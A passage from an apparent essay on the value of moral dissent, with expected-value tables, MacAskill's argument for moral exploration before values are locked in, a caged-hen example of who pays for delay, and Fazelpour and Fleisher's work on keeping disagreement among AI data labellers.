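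1. If the majority is right, full agreement is worth 100 × 10, or 1,000 units. With dissent, the total is 900.
2. If the majority is wrong, full agreement is worth −1,000.
3. If the majority is wrong but there are dissenters, the chance that the mistake is still in place in year *t* is 0.98 to the power *t* − 1. Adding these chances over 100 years gives (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰)/0.02, or about 43.4 years of error. The other 56.6 years are good ones, so after subtracting the 100 units that dissent costs, the total is about 33.
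4. If *p* is the chance that the majority is right, full agreement is worth 1,000*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*), and dissent is worth 900*p* + 33(1 − *p*).
5. The two are equal when 100*p* = 1,033(1 − *p*), which gives a *p* of about 0.91.

Dissent is therefore better if the chance that the majority is right is below about 91%. This threshold rises over longer periods, because the average 50-year wait to discover a mistake takes up a smaller share of the time. In the long run, dissent loses 1 unit every year but gains 20 a year if the majority was wrong, so it is worthwhile when 20(1 − *p*) is greater than 1, which means *p* is below 95%.

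The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the period at 100 years unless it says otherwise.

| Change | Dissent is better if the chance that the majority is right is below |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| The period is 25 years | 76% |
| Dissent costs 3 a year | 74% |
| Dissent costs 0.1 a year | 99% |
| Dissenters have only a 0.2% yearly chance of exposing a mistake | 46% |
| Without dissenters, the society would still have a 1% yearly chance of finding a mistake | 75% |
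| Dissenters also have a 0.2% yearly chance of talking the society out of a correct view | 83% |
| Dissenters also have a 2% yearly chance of talking the society out of a correct view | 43% |

The case for dissent is weakest when dissenters rarely find mistakes, or when they mislead people as often as they correct them. If dissent has only a 0.2% chance of exposing a mistake, as might be true for a question with very weak feedback, it is worth keeping only if the majority is more likely to be wrong than right.

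The calculation also treats dissent as all or nothing. To see how much is worth keeping, suppose the society has 1,000 members, 100 dissenters would together have the 2% chance and cause a loss of 1 unit a year, and each dissenter contributes equally and independently. The table shows the gain or loss over 100 years compared with full agreement.

| Number of dissenters | Majority 60% likely to be right | Majority 90% likely to be right | Majority 99% likely to be right |
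|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | +145 | +18 | −21 |
| 50 | +244 | +23 | −43 |
| 100 | +353 | +13 | −89 |
| 200 | +402 | −50 | −185 |
| 400 | +297 | −226 | −383 |

A society that is 60% sure of its view should want about 200 dissenters, and one that is 90% sure should want about 50. Beyond a certain number, extra dissenters mostly find mistakes that others would have found anyway. If 200 dissenters all got their views from one website, they would be only as useful as a much smaller number of independent dissenters.

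### MacAskill's case for moral exploration

The philosopher William MacAskill is concerned with periods much longer than a century. His book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) compares society today to molten glass, which people can shape only until it sets. Crooked Timber's critical review, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, highlights the book's claim that values are malleable at an early stage and rigid later.

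1. People can still change their society's values, but a future development, such as advanced AI, could fix some set of values for a very long time.
2. Our values probably contain serious mistakes that we cannot yet see.
3. If someone locks those values in, nobody will be able to correct the mistakes.
4. Reason, empathy and debate tend to improve people's values.
5. Therefore, people should explore different moral views before anyone takes a step that could lock values in.

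MacAskill's example of a moral explorer is Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century campaigner against slavery whom many people thought a weirdo. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022), MacAskill writes that moral progress needs "morally motivated heretics" who can endure ridicule, such as people who care about pigs and chickens. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) reports that if values are going to be locked in anyway, he wants them to be open-minded and "morally exploratory".

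He has kept to this view. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued against aiming for a particular utopia, because we know too little about what the best future would be. His essay *Viatopia*, published the month before, names the alternative. A passage quoted in the online discussion thread *peterbarnett's shortform* describes viatopia as a state from which society can "steer itself towards a truly wonderful outcome". This fits the doubt in *Convergence and Compromise* that people will reach the right view by default.

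The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel suggested that if moral progress is a random walk and we have been lucky so far, a thousand years of reflection could make our values worse. MacAskill replied that it is not a random walk, because the best arguments influence what people believe, though he called this "a weak force, unfortunately". The calculation shows how much this matters. If dissenters are ten times as likely to correct a mistake as to create one, exploration is worthwhile even for a society that is 80% sure of its view, but if they are equally likely to do either, it is worthwhile only for a society that thinks it is probably wrong.

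The reviewer at Crooked Timber also complains that MacAskill pays too little attention to conscience. If dissent matters only because it exposes mistakes, a society has no reason to tolerate a dissenter whose view it has already examined and rejected. Rawls would tolerate her anyway, as long as she accepted fair terms of cooperation, because he thinks reasonable people do not force their outlooks on one another.

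### Who pays for waiting

Exploration takes time, and if the prevailing view is the worse one, the people it wrongs suffer in the meantime. Even with dissenters, the society in the calculation spent an average of 43 years acting on the worse view. The calculation gives the same totals whoever suffers during those years, but in practice the people who recommend patience are seldom the ones who suffer. Condorcet's plan for gradual emancipation, for example, would have kept slaves in bondage for longer to protect their owners.

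Suppose a country allows farmers to cage hens, and its citizens have become 90% sure that this is wrong. On the same scale as before, a ban has an expected value of +8 a year, and continuing to allow cages has an expected value of −8. Waiting ten years for more certainty therefore loses 160 units of expected value compared with banning cages now. If the citizens are mistaken, they have about an 18% chance of finding out during those ten years, so the overall chance that waiting will change their minds is under 2%. They could also keep discussing the question after passing a ban.

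Delay makes sense mainly if acting would stop people from learning or would be hard to undo. MacAskill worries about steps that lock values in, and a country can repeal a ban on cages, so his argument gives little reason to postpone one.

A mistaken ban would also wrong people, because poor households would pay more for eggs for no good reason. But those households can vote and protest, so the country would probably discover its mistake fairly soon, whereas hens can do neither. This is a reason to protect those who cannot complain, but only when the evidence is evenly balanced and there is some evidence that they can suffer.

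### Disagreement among the people who build AI

AI developers who use human judgements have to decide how much disagreement to keep. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, call it "perspectival homogenization" when some part of a system's development unjustifiably suppresses relevant disagreement. They are concerned with how developers build a single system, not with whether a population's views become more alike.

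Suppose five people label an online post, and only one recognises a phrase in it as a slur. If the developer goes by majority vote, the post counts as harmless and the system learns to let similar posts through, even though the person who was outvoted knew the most about it.

Fazelpour and Fleisher expect disagreement to help most when a task is complex or uncertain, or requires knowledge that people gain from their circumstances. They expect it to matter less in routine work, and they do not think every minority opinion is worth keeping. They argue that disagreement matters beyond subjective questions, since specialists also disagree in useful ways when they label medical data. They also warn developers against assuming that any member of a marginalised group will have the relevant knowledge. People usually gain it by reflecting on their situation with others and resisting unfair treatment,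 so developers may do better to work with community leaders and advocacy groups.

One recommendation is to collect people's reasons as well as their verdicts. If one of five labellers misread a post, her reasons would show that her vote should count for less. If two people reach the same conclusion for different reasons, the conclusion is better supported. A record of the disagreement also helps people who use the data judge how confident to be in it.

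This advice partly conflicts with the value of independence. Fazelpour and Fleisher criticise developers for having labellers work alone, because labellers then never have to answer objections. But people who discuss a question first may all adopt one person's mistake. A developer could get some of both benefits by asking labellers separately for their judgements and reasons, then showing them one another's reasons and recording whether they change their minds.

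Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest that an AI system present competing views evenly when they are equally justified. When there is a justified consensus, they suggest giving each view space roughly in proportion to its support, because equal space would make outlying views seem better supported than they are. An assistant could then treat different choices about caring for elderly parents evenly without presenting the wrongness of marital rape as an open question. For factory-farmed meat, however, someone first has to judge whether the competing views are equally justified, and that judgement would affect the answer every user gets.

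### Acting on a view while protecting those who reject it

A society could act on its best current view while its institutions protect people who argue against it. Mill drew a similar line between criticising corn dealers in print and stirring up a mob against them. Much of the harm from dissent comes from dissenters who act on their views. A law that stops farmers from caging hens but lets them campaign for its repeal would prevent most of the harm they could do to hens. If laws like this cut the harm from dissent from 1 unit a year to 0.1, dissent would be worth keeping until the majority was about 99% likely to be right.

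Familiar protections include free speech and laws that lapse unless parliament renews them. Wu and O'Connor suggest that funding bodies could coordinate which topics scientists work on, and a similar body could pay for research into neglected moral positions. An AI assistant could give its best current answer, say how confident it is, and add the strongest objection without being asked.

People who are free to dissent may still not do so, as Mill recognised. If everybody's assistant defends the ban on cages, the campaign for repeal may die out from lack of interest, and legal protection for dissent won't prevent that. So institutions may have to seek out dissenters as well as tolerate them.

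The position also has to allow for Zollman's finding that people can learn about a method only if somebody uses it. In simulations in *Better than Best*, groups whose members switched to any solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one available. This supports leaving people free to choose among good ways of life, such as different arrangements for raising children, even if an AI assistant rates one slightly better than the rest.

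It is harder to know what to do when dissent consists of doing what the majority condemns. A farmer who thinks that hens do well in a new kind of cage can show it only by keeping some hens in one. The country could license and inspect a few such farms, but if the majority is right, those hens will suffer to provide the evidence. Nobody should consider a similar trial in the town with the 100 husbands, because the wives can already say what it is like.
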